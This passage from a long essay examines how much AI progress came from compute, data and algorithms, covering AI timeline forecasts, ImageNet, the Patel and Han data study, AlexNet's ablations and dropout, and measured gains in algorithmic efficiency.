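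Alexander also thinks events have ruled out the short-horizon anchor, because by early 2026 AI systems could do tasks that take people hours. He confuses the length of a task with the length of a model's training examples. A model that learned mostly by predicting the next token, a horizon of about a second, can now work for hours, which suggests that short-horizon training is more effective than Cotra assumed in 2020. Her 2022 revision had moved toward this view.

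### Forecasts of 2025 and 2026

Newer forecasts have mostly stopped using the brain to estimate how much compute AI needs, but they still estimate when the available compute will reach the required level. The AI Futures Project forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's original model started from METR's time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the AI completes half the time. The forecasters judged how long a horizon an automated coder would need, worked out how much effective compute that implied, and estimated when AI would have it.

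Performance on real tasks is a better guide than a worm's nervous system, but forecasters still have to choose a threshold. Alexander reports the group's guess that AI would seriously speed up its own development once its time horizon reached somewhere between a few weeks and a few months. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extrapolates a doubling of time horizons every 170 days. At that rate, choosing three months instead of three weeks delays the forecast by only about a year.

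The Redwood forecast has no compute requirement. It extends the trend until AI can do month-long tasks with 80 per cent reliability, which takes about four years. Compute is still a reason to doubt the forecast, because growth in compute will probably start to slow around then, and the trend might slow with it.

One of the AI Futures forecasters, answering a sceptical reader, defended extrapolation partly by arguing that forecasts based on the brain's operations per second had done well. Moravec's record is therefore used to support the AI Futures model, although the model no longer uses his method.

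How much such a model still relies on compute depends on what effective compute includes. The group estimates that GPT-5 had about 10,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4. OpenAI has not published GPT-5's training compute, but if it matched Grok 4's, it was about 25 times GPT-4's. The remaining factor of 400 would have to come from better algorithms, better data and new kinds of training.

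## How much of the progress was due to data?

Estimates of effective compute usually combine the gains from better data and better algorithms, so they don't show how much each contributed. Some researchers think most of the progress, both before and after 2012, came from data.

### More text or a better method?

In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) asked how best to spend a fixed amount of time improving a grammar checker at Microsoft. They could refine a learning algorithm, invent a new one, or give an existing one much more text. They tried the last option first because it took the least effort.

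The task was to choose between commonly confused words, such as "then" and "than". The program was given a sentence with the word blanked out and had to use the surrounding words to choose the right one. Training examples didn't need to be labeled by hand, because any well-edited text already contains the right answers. Even so, researchers had trained such programs on less than a million words. Banko and Brill collected a billion and trained four simple learning methods on increasingly large portions of the text. Each tenfold increase in text brought roughly the same gain in accuracy, and accuracy was still rising at a billion words.

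In a companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, Banko and Brill report that the worst method trained on about 20 million words beat the best one trained on a million. They suggest that the field should put more effort into collecting text and less into comparing methods on small datasets.

But Banko and Brill's results also show that the choice of method mattered. The simplest program only counted which word had appeared between the same two neighbours. It was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion, because the other methods made better use of the extra text. They also examined the mistakes one method still made after training on all billion words. More text might have fixed 57 per cent of them, but 42 per cent depended on information the program did not use, such as the meaning of a distant part of the sentence.

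Labels were free only for tasks like choosing between "then" and "than". When Banko and Brill used programs to label extra text for that task, accuracy rose from 96.2 per cent to 97.2 with 100 million words, but fell to 95.9 with 500 million. With a billion correctly labelled words, it reached 98.8.

In 2009, the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira published *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. Its title became a slogan for the view that data matters more than algorithms, but they made the narrower claim that simple models with a lot of data "trump more elaborate models based on less data". That claim doesn't cover elaborate models trained on just as much data.

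"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" explained why data had worked so well for translation and speech recognition. People translate documents and transcribe speech anyway, so millions of examples already exist. Nobody routinely draws diagrams of sentence structure, so experts have to produce the examples a program would learn from, which is slow and expensive. For some tasks there seemed to be a threshold in the amount of data needed. One program removed unwanted objects from photographs by filling the gap with pieces of other photographs. The same algorithm did badly with thousands of photographs to draw on and quite well with millions.

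Halevy and colleagues thought a trillion words from the web could support a complete model of certain tasks "if only we knew how to extract the model from the data". That is a large condition, and they were only half right about how to meet it. They recommended learning from unlabelled text, as language models now do. But they recommended memorising phrases and relying on the words people already use, because they thought abstract representations were hard to learn and tended to lose information. Neural networks have since succeeded largely by learning abstract representations.

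### What ImageNet changed

When Fei-Fei Li began thinking about ImageNet in 2006, most computer vision researchers were trying to improve their algorithms. Li and Krishna (2022) recall in *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars* that the most popular dataset for object recognition covered only 20 kinds of object. Li assumed that even the best algorithm would fail in the real world if its training pictures did not reflect the world's variety. For example, a program has to recognise a poodle seen from the side, in a kitchen or wearing a bandana.

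ImageNet changed the problem that researchers worked on. A team could design templates by hand for 20 categories of object, but not for 20,000. Some researchers thought it was premature to attempt thousands of objects when programs could not yet recognise one reliably.

Building the dataset also depended heavily on method. Search engines mostly returned neat, centred pictures, so the team searched for phrases such as "German shepherd in the kitchen" and translated its queries into other languages. Li calculated that students would need 90 years to collect the images by hand. A graduate student then told her about Mechanical Turk, Amazon's new marketplace for small online jobs. Between 2007 and 2009, about 50,000 people in 167 countries labelled the pictures, and the team built statistical models of the workers' behaviour to filter out wrong labels.

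Every team in the annual ImageNet contest got the same training images, so data does not explain AlexNet's lead over its rivals in 2012 or why neural networks failed to win in 2010 and 2011. The winning error rate fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 2.7 per cent in 2017, although the training set hardly changed.

*Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu et al., 2014) introduced GoogLeNet, the Google network that won the ImageNet competition in 2014. The paper described recent progress as "mainly a consequence of new ideas, algorithms and improved network architectures". GoogLeNet had a twelfth as many parameters as AlexNet and was much more accurate. But it also needed about twice as much computation per image, and its designers were likely to think architectures important because they had just invented one.

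ImageNet was still important, because a network as large as AlexNet would have memorised a small dataset instead of learning anything general from it. The dataset made the later improvements possible, but it cannot explain the differences between systems that all used it.

### Eighteen years against three

Alexander Wissner-Gross, a scientist and entrepreneur, suggested in *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a 2016 essay for Edge, that datasets might be the main limit on progress towards human-level AI. As evidence, he compared the ages of the algorithm and the dataset behind each of six famous results.

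| Result | Algorithm and its age | Dataset and its age |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model, 10 years | Spoken newspaper articles and other texts, 3 years |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | NegaScout search, 14 years | 700,000 grandmaster games, 6 years |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical translation, 17 years | Web and news pages, under 1 year |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture-of-experts, 20 years | Wikipedia and other texts, 1 year |
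| GoogLeNet, 2014 | Convolutional network, 25 years | ImageNet, 4 years |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | Q-learning, 23 years | Collection of Atari games, 2 years |
| Average | 18 years | Under 3 years |

The pattern is striking, but Wissner-Gross dated algorithms from their earliest ancestor and some datasets from their latest version, so the two columns do not measure the same thing. He dated GoogLeNet's algorithm to 1989, the year he gave for convolutional networks, though its own design was new in 2014. He dated Watson's data to the last update of its texts, though one of them, Wikipedia, began in 2001. If GoogLeNet's algorithm counts as new and Watson's data as ten years old, the averages become 14 years for algorithms and about 4 for datasets. That halves the ratio between them, and other dating choices would change it again.

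He also chose six of the most publicised successes of three decades. A fair test would include datasets that led to no breakthrough within three years, and there must be many. Two of his examples also depended on computation. Deep Blue relied mainly on search and custom chips, and would not have beaten Kasparov with only an old collection of grandmaster games. The Atari collection is a set of games, so the program had to produce its own training data by playing them, which takes computation.

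The biggest problem is that a short gap between a dataset's release and a breakthrough does not show what had been holding a field back. Researchers usually work with recent data and recent computers, so hardware, which Wissner-Gross left out, would have a short average gap too. Cause and effect can also run the other way, because a company ready to build a translation system collects the text for it.

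He wrote in his essay that, with the right datasets, existing algorithms and hardware might be enough within a few years for machines to pass standard human exams or write long creative works. Machines now do both, but the language models that do so use the Transformer, which Google introduced in 2017, and training GPT-3 took about 600,000 times as much compute as training AlexNet.

### From one million images to 300 million

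In the five years after AlexNet, graphics processors became faster and networks became larger, but most researchers still trained on about a million images. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) studied the effect of training on far more. They used a private Google collection of 300 million images, which an algorithm had labelled from web pages and users' behaviour. About a fifth of the labels were wrong; some pictures of tortoiseshell glasses, for example, were labelled "tortoise".

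They trained a 101-layer convolutional network on this collection and then adapted it to other tasks. The table gives the network's scores, out of 100, on two standard tests of finding and naming objects in photographs.

| First training on | COCO test | PASCAL VOC test |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1.2 million images) | 34.3 | 76.3 |
| The 300 million images | 36.7 | 81.4 |
| ImageNet, then the 300 million | 37.4 | 81.3 |

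The researchers also trained networks on random samples of 10, 30 and 100 million images. Scores rose with the logarithm of the number of images, and larger networks benefited more. On COCO, a 50-layer network gained 1.9 points from the 300 million images, and a 152-layer network gained 3.

This experiment is weaker evidence for the importance of data than it looks, because compute increased too, and the logarithmic curve reflects the combined effect of both. Each network went through its sample four times, so thirty times as many images meant thirty times as much training. The run on all 300 million images took two months on 50 graphics processors and used about seven times as many training steps as the ImageNet run.

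Training longer on ImageNet would probably not have achieved the same result, because the network trained on it had already gone through the images about 150 times and had stopped improving. The larger collection made it worthwhile to use more compute, since the COCO score rose from 35.0 after 1.3 passes to 36.8 after four and was still rising when the researchers stopped.

Two later papers support parts of this. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) reviews several studies of very large image collections. In all of them, the size of the network limited the gain from more images, but a large collection clearly helped if the task the network was first trained on resembled the final one. In *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021), Google trained the same model, without extra compute, on 300 million images and on an expanded collection of nearly 3 billion. The larger collection produced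 a better model even before training had covered 300 million images. At that point neither model had seen an image twice, so the number of images cannot explain the difference. The expanded collection presumably had a better mix of pictures or better labels.

### Old recipes, new text

In September 2026 Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han tried to separate the effect of better data from that of better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025 they chose one public recipe for training a language model (the design of the network, the procedure for adjusting its weights and similar choices) and one public collection of text. The oldest recipe was for GPT-2 and the newest was for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They then trained models using all 49 combinations of recipe and text.

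The researchers compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, because comparing loss on one fixed text would have favoured models trained on whichever collection most resembled it. They also repeated the training at different levels of compute, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and at each level looked for the best balance between model size and amount of text. This let them convert a better score into a compute-equivalent gain, meaning how many times more compute the older recipe or text would need to match the newer one.

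At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data gave a 12.0-fold gain and six years of better models gave a 3.7-fold gain. Patel and Han concluded that the two effects were mostly independent. Across the 49 combinations of model and data, a model effect plus a data effect accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in scores.

When Patel and Han changed the recipe and the text together, they measured a compute gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Independent gains should have multiplied to 44-fold, so the two evidently overlap, and the share credited to each depends on which change comes first. The following table assumes that both separate figures start from the 2019 recipe and text.

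| Order of changes | Gain from the first | Gain from the second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data, then new model | 12 (data) | about 1.25 (model) | 15 |
| New model, then new data | 3.7 (model) | about 4 (data) | 15 |

Data accounts for nearly all of the progress in the first order, while the two contribute about equally in the second. Data is therefore important in either order, though the exact numbers are uncertain, partly because Patel and Han could not tune every setting of every recipe.

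The experiment also measured something different from the earlier studies. By DeepMind's rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to train a model of roughly 290 million parameters on 6 billion tokens. Even the 2019 collection, made up of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, contained 9 billion. More text would have made little difference, so the 12-fold gain must have come mostly from better text. The 2025 collection was selected from a far larger set of web pages by a program trained to predict which text improves a model.

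If a program selects text because it raises scores on tests like these, some of the gain may not carry over to other work. The choice of test also matters. The Pile, one of the collections, includes medical papers, court opinions, patents and computer code, and it did worse than the 2019 collection. Patel and Han suspect that such material helps little with everyday multiple-choice questions in English. A programming test might have ranked the collections quite differently.

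A more serious objection is that the experiment was small. GPT-3 took 30,000 times as much training compute as the largest models in the experiment, and Grok 4 about 50 million times as much. Patel and Han themselves expect careful selection to matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text too. Strict selection can even hurt large models, because it leaves so little text that they have to train on the same pages dozens of times. Improvements to models, on the other hand, often help mainly in large training runs, as already mentioned. Both effects make data look more important in a small experiment than it would at the frontier.

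The study also leaves out everything after pretraining, as well as text written by models or commissioned from experts. It uses only one recipe and one collection for each year, so a different choice could have changed the result.

### Is data a separate cause?

If "data" means the quantity of data, most of its contribution is already included in training compute, since a language model's training compute is roughly proportional to its size multiplied by the number of tokens it is trained on. When a company enlarges its model and its training text in equal proportion, as DeepMind recommended, half of the growth in compute on a logarithmic scale comes from the extra text. Crediting progress to compute and then separately to the quantity of data therefore counts some of the same growth twice.

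Better data is closer to an idea, because somebody has to work out how to recognise a useful web page or catch a careless labeller, and the solution is usually an algorithm. Many estimates of algorithmic progress include such improvements without identifying them. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that they make up most of the total. Spending on data supports his view. Epoch AI notes that one supplier of training data, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were spending billions on data.

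But data and methods also depend on each other. Beren counts the success of reinforcement learning for language models as both an algorithmic breakthrough and a data breakthrough. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers, so it could not begin until pretraining had made models good enough to sometimes give them.

Training data can also be a product of earlier compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from the outputs of a larger one, BERT. It kept 97 per cent of BERT's abilities and took 3 per cent as much compute to train, but that figure leaves out the compute used to train BERT, whose outputs it needed. AlphaGo Zero is a clearer example because it generated its own training data by playing games against itself.

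The supply of text and pictures that people produced for their own reasons remains a separate cause. A researcher in 1990 could not have collected millions of photographs of ordinary objects with any algorithm or computer, because hardly anyone had a digital camera and there was no web to put the pictures on. ImageNet depended on digital cameras, the web, and a website where thousands of strangers would label photographs for pennies. All three came from outside AI research, much as graphics cards did.

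This supply is also limited. Most of the collections Patel and Han compared are different selections from one public archive of web pages, Common Crawl. Selecting from a fixed archive brings smaller gains once the best pages are in use. Companies can have models write new text, but generating that data takes compute.

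## Would the old algorithms have worked on newer hardware?

Researchers have tried old methods on new machines, and newer methods on a network small enough for an old machine, though nobody can test how the 1990s would have gone with graphics cards and ImageNet.

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to popularise backpropagation in 1986, has often explained why it then disappointed people for so long. The best-known version of his answer has four parts, as Gao lists them in *A brief history of deep learning*:

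1. The labelled datasets were thousands of times too small.
2. The computers were millions of times too slow.
3. Researchers set the initial weights "in a stupid way".
4. They used the wrong non-linearity, the simple function that each unit applies to its sum.

The GPU-and-data account covers data and computers, but the initial weights and the non-linearity are matters of method, which somebody could in principle have corrected on any computer.

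Hinton's emphasis has varied. In *The ups and downs of back propagation*, a lecture from his 2012 online course, he said the computers had been only thousands of times too slow and the datasets hundreds of times too small, and he did not mention the non-linearity. In the abstract of an apparently earlier talk, *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings*, he blamed a lack of labelled data and the difficulty of finding good weights, and did not mention computers. In *Hinton Turing Lecture 2018 Deep Learning*, he listed several technical advances but called the increase in computing power "the deciding factor". His four reasons are plausible, but they don't establish how much each one mattered.

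### Backpropagation on a graphics card

By 2010 the best programs for reading handwritten digits had become elaborate. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, tested whether a simple program could do as well. They used ordinary backpropagation on a gaming graphics card to train the simplest kind of deep network, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. They used MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Their best network had five hidden layers (the layers between input and output) and 12 million weights. It misread 35 of the test digits, compared with the previous record of 39.

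Training took 114.5 hours. The graphics card ran backpropagation about 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor, which would have needed about six months. Processors of the late 1990s were at least 20 times slower still, so one run would have taken at least ten years. The smaller deep networks that people could train at the time had seemed no better than shallow ones, so there was little reason to attempt such a long run. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". A follow-up, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), beat all earlier published results by combining several networks.

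This is the best evidence that old methods mostly needed faster machines. But four fewer mistakes in 10,000 is a tiny margin, and digits are an unusually favourable test. Before every pass through the training set, the program rotated, stretched and bent all 60,000 images, partly to imitate the wobble of handwriting. The network therefore rarely trained on the same image twice and could not memorise them. This works because a slightly bent 4 is still a 4. Distorting a photograph of a poodle in a kitchen cannot produce one of a different poodle in the snow, so for photographs computation is a much poorer substitute for labelled data.

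Photographs are also much larger. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, while AlexNet's input was about 150,000 numbers. Connecting every input to a first layer of 2,500 units, as in the record-breaking digit network, would take 376 million weights, six times as many as AlexNet had in total. Photographs needed convolution, which was also an old idea.

### Initial weights and non-linearities

The traditional non-linearity was the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any sum into a number between 0 and 1. The curve is almost flat at both ends. A unit in a flat part is "saturated", which means a small change in its weights barely affects its output. Backpropagation then computes almost no adjustment for those weights or for earlier layers.

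Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, trained networks with up to five hidden layers and recorded what happened inside them. In deep sigmoid networks, the last hidden layer soon saturated near 0. A network with four hidden layers eventually recovered, but one with five never did. They suggested that the layer saturates because the hidden layers start out random and produce nothing useful, so training first pushes their outputs towards zero to stop them interfering. The sigmoid curve is flat near an output of zero, so learning slows there. The hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, is a similar curve that runs from −1 to 1, but it is steepest at zero, so the network can go on learning.

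The initial weights caused a separate problem. A common rule was to draw each weight at random from between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of units in the previous layer. With a tanh network, this cuts the variance of the signal to about a third at every layer. After five layers the variance is down to 1/243, and the signal is about a sixteenth of its original size. The error signal shrinks in the same way on its journey back. Glorot and Bengio proposed a wider range:

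±√(6 / (units in the previous layer + units in the next layer))

This keeps both signals at roughly the same strength throughout the network. The table gives the share of test images that networks with five hidden layers got wrong.

| Network | Synthetic shapes | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | Small ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, common rule | 82.6% | 2.2% | 57.3% | 70.7% |
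| Tanh, common rule | 27.2% | 1.8% | 55.9% | 70.6% |
| Tanh, new rule | 15.6% | 1.6% | 52.9% | 68.6% |

The sigmoid network did little better than guessing on the synthetic shapes, which had nine possible answers, and the two corrections together made the task manageable. The corrections mattered far less for digits, so Cireşan and colleagues had tested the old algorithm on a task where bad choices did less harm.

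Their own choices were also better than the word "plain" suggests, and avoided both of the mistakes on Hinton's list, whether by luck or by trial and error. They used a form of tanh and drew the initial weights from between −0.05 and 0.05. For the hidden layers of their best network, that limit of 0.05 is above the 0.02 to 0.036 given by the common rule and within the 0.037 to 0.063 given by Glorot and Bengio's formula.

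Yann LeCun had largely avoided the problems of bad initial weights and sigmoids in 1989. His network for reading digits used tanh, and he adjusted the range of the initial weights to the number of inputs. Hinton says in *The ups and downs of back propagation* that deep networks did not work in the 1990s, except for convolutional ones. AlexNet was a convolutional network, and its designers did not use Glorot and Bengio's formula for initial weights. Bad initial weights and sigmoids help explain why researchers gave up on deep networks in general, but they are a poor explanation for why convolutional networks did not win before 2012.

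### Rectified units and dropout

AlexNet did use a newer non-linearity, the rectified linear unit, which passes on a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Its slope is always 1 for positive sums, so it doesn't saturate as the sum grows. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky and colleagues found that a small four-layer network reached a training error of 25 per cent six times as fast with rectified units as with tanh.

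If AlexNet itself had learned six times more slowly, training would have taken about five weeks instead of five or six days. A sixfold gain equals about five years of Moore's law. That is a lot for such a simple change, but small compared with the growth in computing power since the 1980s.

Rectified units also helped make unsupervised pre-training often unnecessary. In the mid-2000s Hinton and others had found that deep networks learned better if they first trained each layer on unlabelled data. The abstract of Hinton's talk *Deep Learning* (2015) credits this method with starting the revival of research on deep networks. In 2009 two of Hinton's students combined it with GPUs and, on a fairly small database, slightly beat speech recognition systems that had taken 30 years to develop. But Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, found that networks of rectified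 units could reach their best performance without pre-training when there were plenty of labelled examples. AlexNet did not use pre-training either.

AlexNet used dropout to avoid memorising its training images. For each image, the program switches off half the units in certain layers at random. Because any of a unit's partners may be switched off, the unit has to learn something useful in many combinations. The effect resembles training a huge number of different networks and averaging them, but dropout takes far less computation. After training, the network uses all its units and halves their outputs to compensate.

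AlexNet used dropout in two of its last three layers, which held most of its parameters. Without dropout, the network overfitted substantially: it did well on the training images but much worse on new ones. Dropout also roughly doubled the number of training steps, so it was more practical on a fast machine.

### What AlexNet's designers tested

Krizhevsky and colleagues also ran several ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributes. The table shows how many percentage points each part took off the error rate. Top-1 error counts only the network's first guess.

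| Part | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| A second graphics card, with about twice as many filters in most convolutional layers | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Normalisation, which scales a unit's output by the activity of nearby units | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Overlap between the regions that the network summarises | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Random colour changes in the training images | Over 1 | – |
| Any one of the middle convolutional layers | About 2 | – |

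None of these parts alone, including the second graphics card, comes close to explaining a single AlexNet network's eight-point lead over the runner-up on top-5 error. On these figures, a version that fitted on one card would also have won easily. But removing parts one at a time cannot show how a network would have performed without any of the recent ideas, and these tests do not quantify dropout's effect.

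Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues introduced dropout in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, published a few months before the 2012 ImageNet contest. They tested it on images from the 2010 contest, using a network much like AlexNet. Dropout reduced the share of test images for which the network's first guess was wrong from 48.6 to 42.4 per cent. The lowest error rate previously published for those images was 45.7 per cent.

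The effect of dropout counts against the GPU-and-data account. Without dropout, the network was slightly worse than the best conventional system, even though it had the graphics cards and the million labelled images. Adding dropout put it clearly ahead. This evidence comes from one network and from the inventors of the method, who might have found another way to limit memorisation if dropout had not worked. Still, it suggests that hardware and data alone would have produced a respectable result in 2012, but not a decisive win.

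### LeCun's digit reader, 33 years later

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network, then improved it with modern methods. The network had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 small images of digits. The original data seem to be lost, so Karpathy used MNIST digits shrunk to the same size. His copy made 82 mistakes on 2,007 test images, compared with 102 for the original. Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023), a course exercise, is based on his blog post about the experiment.

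The original network took three days to train on a Sun workstation. Karpathy's laptop trained it in 90 seconds, about 3,000 times faster, without using its graphics processor. The extra speed didn't make the network more accurate, since the same calculation gives the same answer at any speed. To reduce the errors, he had to change the method or the data.

| Version | Mistakes on 2,007 images |
|---|---|
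| 1989 methods and amount of data | 82 |
| With a modern measure of error | 87 |
| Also with a modern procedure for adjusting the weights | 72 |
| Also with training images shifted by up to a pixel | 43 |
| Also with dropout and rectified units | 32 |
| 1989 methods, 50,000 training images | 54 |
| Modern methods, 50,000 training images | 24 |

New methods removed about 60 per cent of the mistakes, and using seven times as much data removed about a third. The methods contributed more regardless of which change was made first. But the largest single improvement came from shifting the images, which makes more data out of the same pictures. Rectified units alone gave no substantial gain in so small a network.

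Both improvements also needed more computation. Karpathy estimated that the modern methods would have taken nearly 12 days on the 1989 Sun workstation instead of three, so a researcher with the ideas of 2022 could have built a much better digit reader in 1989 in under two weeks. He did not give a time for the larger dataset, but training on it involved about 30 times as many image presentations, which would have taken the same machine roughly three months. Karpathy thought that further progress would have required a bigger network and therefore a more powerful computer. Several other modern techniques he knew mainly help to stabilise the training of much larger networks.

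### AlexNet on the computers of the 1990s

Training AlexNet required 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and how long that would have taken in the 1990s depends on the speed a machine could sustain while training a network.

LeCun's 1989 network needed about 64,000 multiply-adds per image, or 384,000 FLOP with the backward pass. The program processed 167,693 images in three days, which comes to about 250,000 FLOP per second.

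Cireşan and colleagues' figures give a rough upper limit for the late 1990s. Their graphics card updated up to five billion weights a second, and each update takes about six FLOP. Dividing the product by 40 for an ordinary processor, and by another 20 for an older one, leaves about 4 × 10⁷ FLOP per second.

Supercomputers were far faster. The top machine in the June 1993 TOP500 ranking, a Connection Machine, ran at about 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second. By 1998 the largest machines reached a few million MIPS by Moravec's count, or about 10¹² FLOP per second. The table uses a third of these speeds as the assumed training speed.

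| Machine | Assumed training speed, FLOP per second | Time to train AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Sun workstation, 1989 | 2.5 × 10⁵ | 64,000 years |
| Ordinary processor, late 1990s | 4 × 10⁷ | 400 years |
| Fastest supercomputer, 1993 | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 9 to 10 months |
| Fastest supercomputer, 1998 | 3.3 × 10¹¹ | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Two GTX 580 cards, 2012 | 10¹² | 5 to 6 days |

These figures are rough, and the supercomputers might have done worse than the table suggests, because their processors would have had to exchange data constantly. But even if the first two rows were wrong by a factor of ten, they would still rule out training AlexNet on a workstation. Hinton's changing numbers also fit the table. The two graphics cards were about four million times as fast as LeCun's workstation and about 25,000 times as fast as a late-1990s processor, so "millions" fits the 1980s and "thousands" is, if anything,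 too low for the 1990s.

By 1998, the most powerful computers in the world could have trained AlexNet. But a new design needs more than one attempt, and twenty trial runs would have taken about a year on a machine that cost tens of millions of dollars, for a method most experts had given up on. People had tried neural networks on earlier supercomputers. Danny Hillis, who designed the Connection Machine, recalls in Web of Stories' *Proving Amdahl's Law wrong* that the machine turned out to be thousands of times too slow for them. He was speaking in 2016 and comparing it with the much larger systems of that time.

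Slow computers also made it harder to find better methods. To choose a learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, Glorot and Bengio trained networks for five million steps with ten images in each. For a network with five hidden layers, each setting they tried took about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, which would have taken a late-1990s processor more than a year. The formula for initial weights could be worked out by hand, but somebody first had to notice what was going wrong. Moravec's argument that fast machines help people find good programs is convincing here, but less so for dropout, which somebody could have discovered on a small network long before 2012.

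### How much of the account survives?

The claim that the hardware and data were new holds up almost entirely. No clever method could have made up for a 400-year training run, and the labelled photographs did not yet exist.

The claim that the algorithms were old holds for backpropagation and convolution, which contributed most to the result, but not for dropout. It is misleading about rectified units, which researchers had only recently shown to work well in deep networks. In his slides for *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, Hinton describes the ingredients of success as a lot of data, a lot of compute and "a few technical tricks". "A few" is about the right number, but one of those tricks seems to have decided whether the network won.

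The claim about timing needs the most revision. Cheap graphics cards and ImageNet explain why AlexNet could not have come much before 2010, but they don't show that the methods of 1990 would have won in 2012. The dropout experiment suggests those methods would have roughly tied or lost. Neural networks would probably still have taken over within a few years. More data would have reduced the memorising that dropout prevents, and faster cards would have made it easier to look for another way to prevent it.

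## How much of the progress since 2012 came from better algorithms?

By 2019, researchers could train a network to AlexNet's accuracy with about a fortieth of the compute, and they had made similar reductions in translation and language modelling. Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by such reductions, because they can then compare the gains from better algorithms and bigger computers in the same unit.

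### How researchers divide the credit

Researchers pick a fixed level of performance, such as AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, and look for the least training compute needed to reach it in each year. If that amount falls from 100 units to 10, the newer method has a compute-equivalent gain of ten.

Suppose a company trains a model with 1,000 times as much compute as before, using methods that are ten times as efficient. Its effective compute, the product of the two, has grown 10,000-fold, so the model should be as good as one trained by the old methods with 10,000 times the compute. Researchers usually divide the credit by counting factors of ten. Here compute contributed three factors of ten and better methods contributed one, so compute gets 75 per cent of the credit.

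This comparison usually involves a model that nobody has trained. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, describe it as a 2012 model scaled up with more compute, parameters and data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". Multiplying the two factors is also valid only if a method's gain is the same at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) states this condition, which some innovations do not meet.

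### Matching AlexNet with less compute

Hernandez and Brown, who worked at OpenAI, took newer image-recognition networks, mostly from public code, and measured how much training each one needed to match AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1 per cent. They multiplied the FLOP per image by the number of images and by the number of passes through ImageNet. These networks set successive records for efficiency:

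| Network | Year | Reduction in passes | Reduction in compute per pass | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11× | 0.38× | 4.3× |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 8.2× | 1.35× | 11× |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 3.8× | 5.5× | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5× | 5.5× | 25× |
| EfficientNet | 2019 | 22× | 2.0× | 44× |

GoogLeNet needed more compute than AlexNet for each pass through the training data, but it matched AlexNet's accuracy in an eleventh as many passes. Between 2012 and 2019, the total compute needed to reach that accuracy fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Moore's law would have made training AlexNet 11 times cheaper over the same period.

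The 44-fold estimate is very sensitive to small choices. AlexNet reached 78.8 per cent, almost its final accuracy, after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its designers had stopped there, the gain would be 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed how quickly the newer networks' learning rates fell during training, which often raised the measured gain two- to fourfold.

Other choices probably made the figure too low. Researchers tune modern networks for final accuracy, not for reaching AlexNet's accuracy as fast as possible. The measurement also starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out whatever AlexNet had improved. In translation, the Transformer matched a 2014 system only three years later with 61 times less compute.

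Hernandez and Brown estimated the growth in effective compute by multiplying the 25-fold gain from algorithms up to 2018 by OpenAI's figure of 300,000-fold growth in the compute of the largest training runs, which gives 7.5 million. Counted in factors of ten, compute contributed about 5.5 and algorithms 1.4, or 20 per cent of the total. Hernandez and Brown thought this share was too low, because the first system to do something new might represent a further hundredfold gain or more. Another hundredfold would raise the algorithms' share to 38 per cent, but nobody has measured this further gain.

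### Harder targets

Cotra's slow forecast relied mainly on this study, whose target soon became easy to reach. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu used published results instead of retraining old networks. They extended an existing dataset of 124 image-recognition models and fitted a formula that predicts a model's accuracy from its compute, number of training images and year. They counted any improvement that came with a later year, and not with more compute or data, as algorithmic progress. On this measure, the compute required to reach a given accuracy halved about every nine months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

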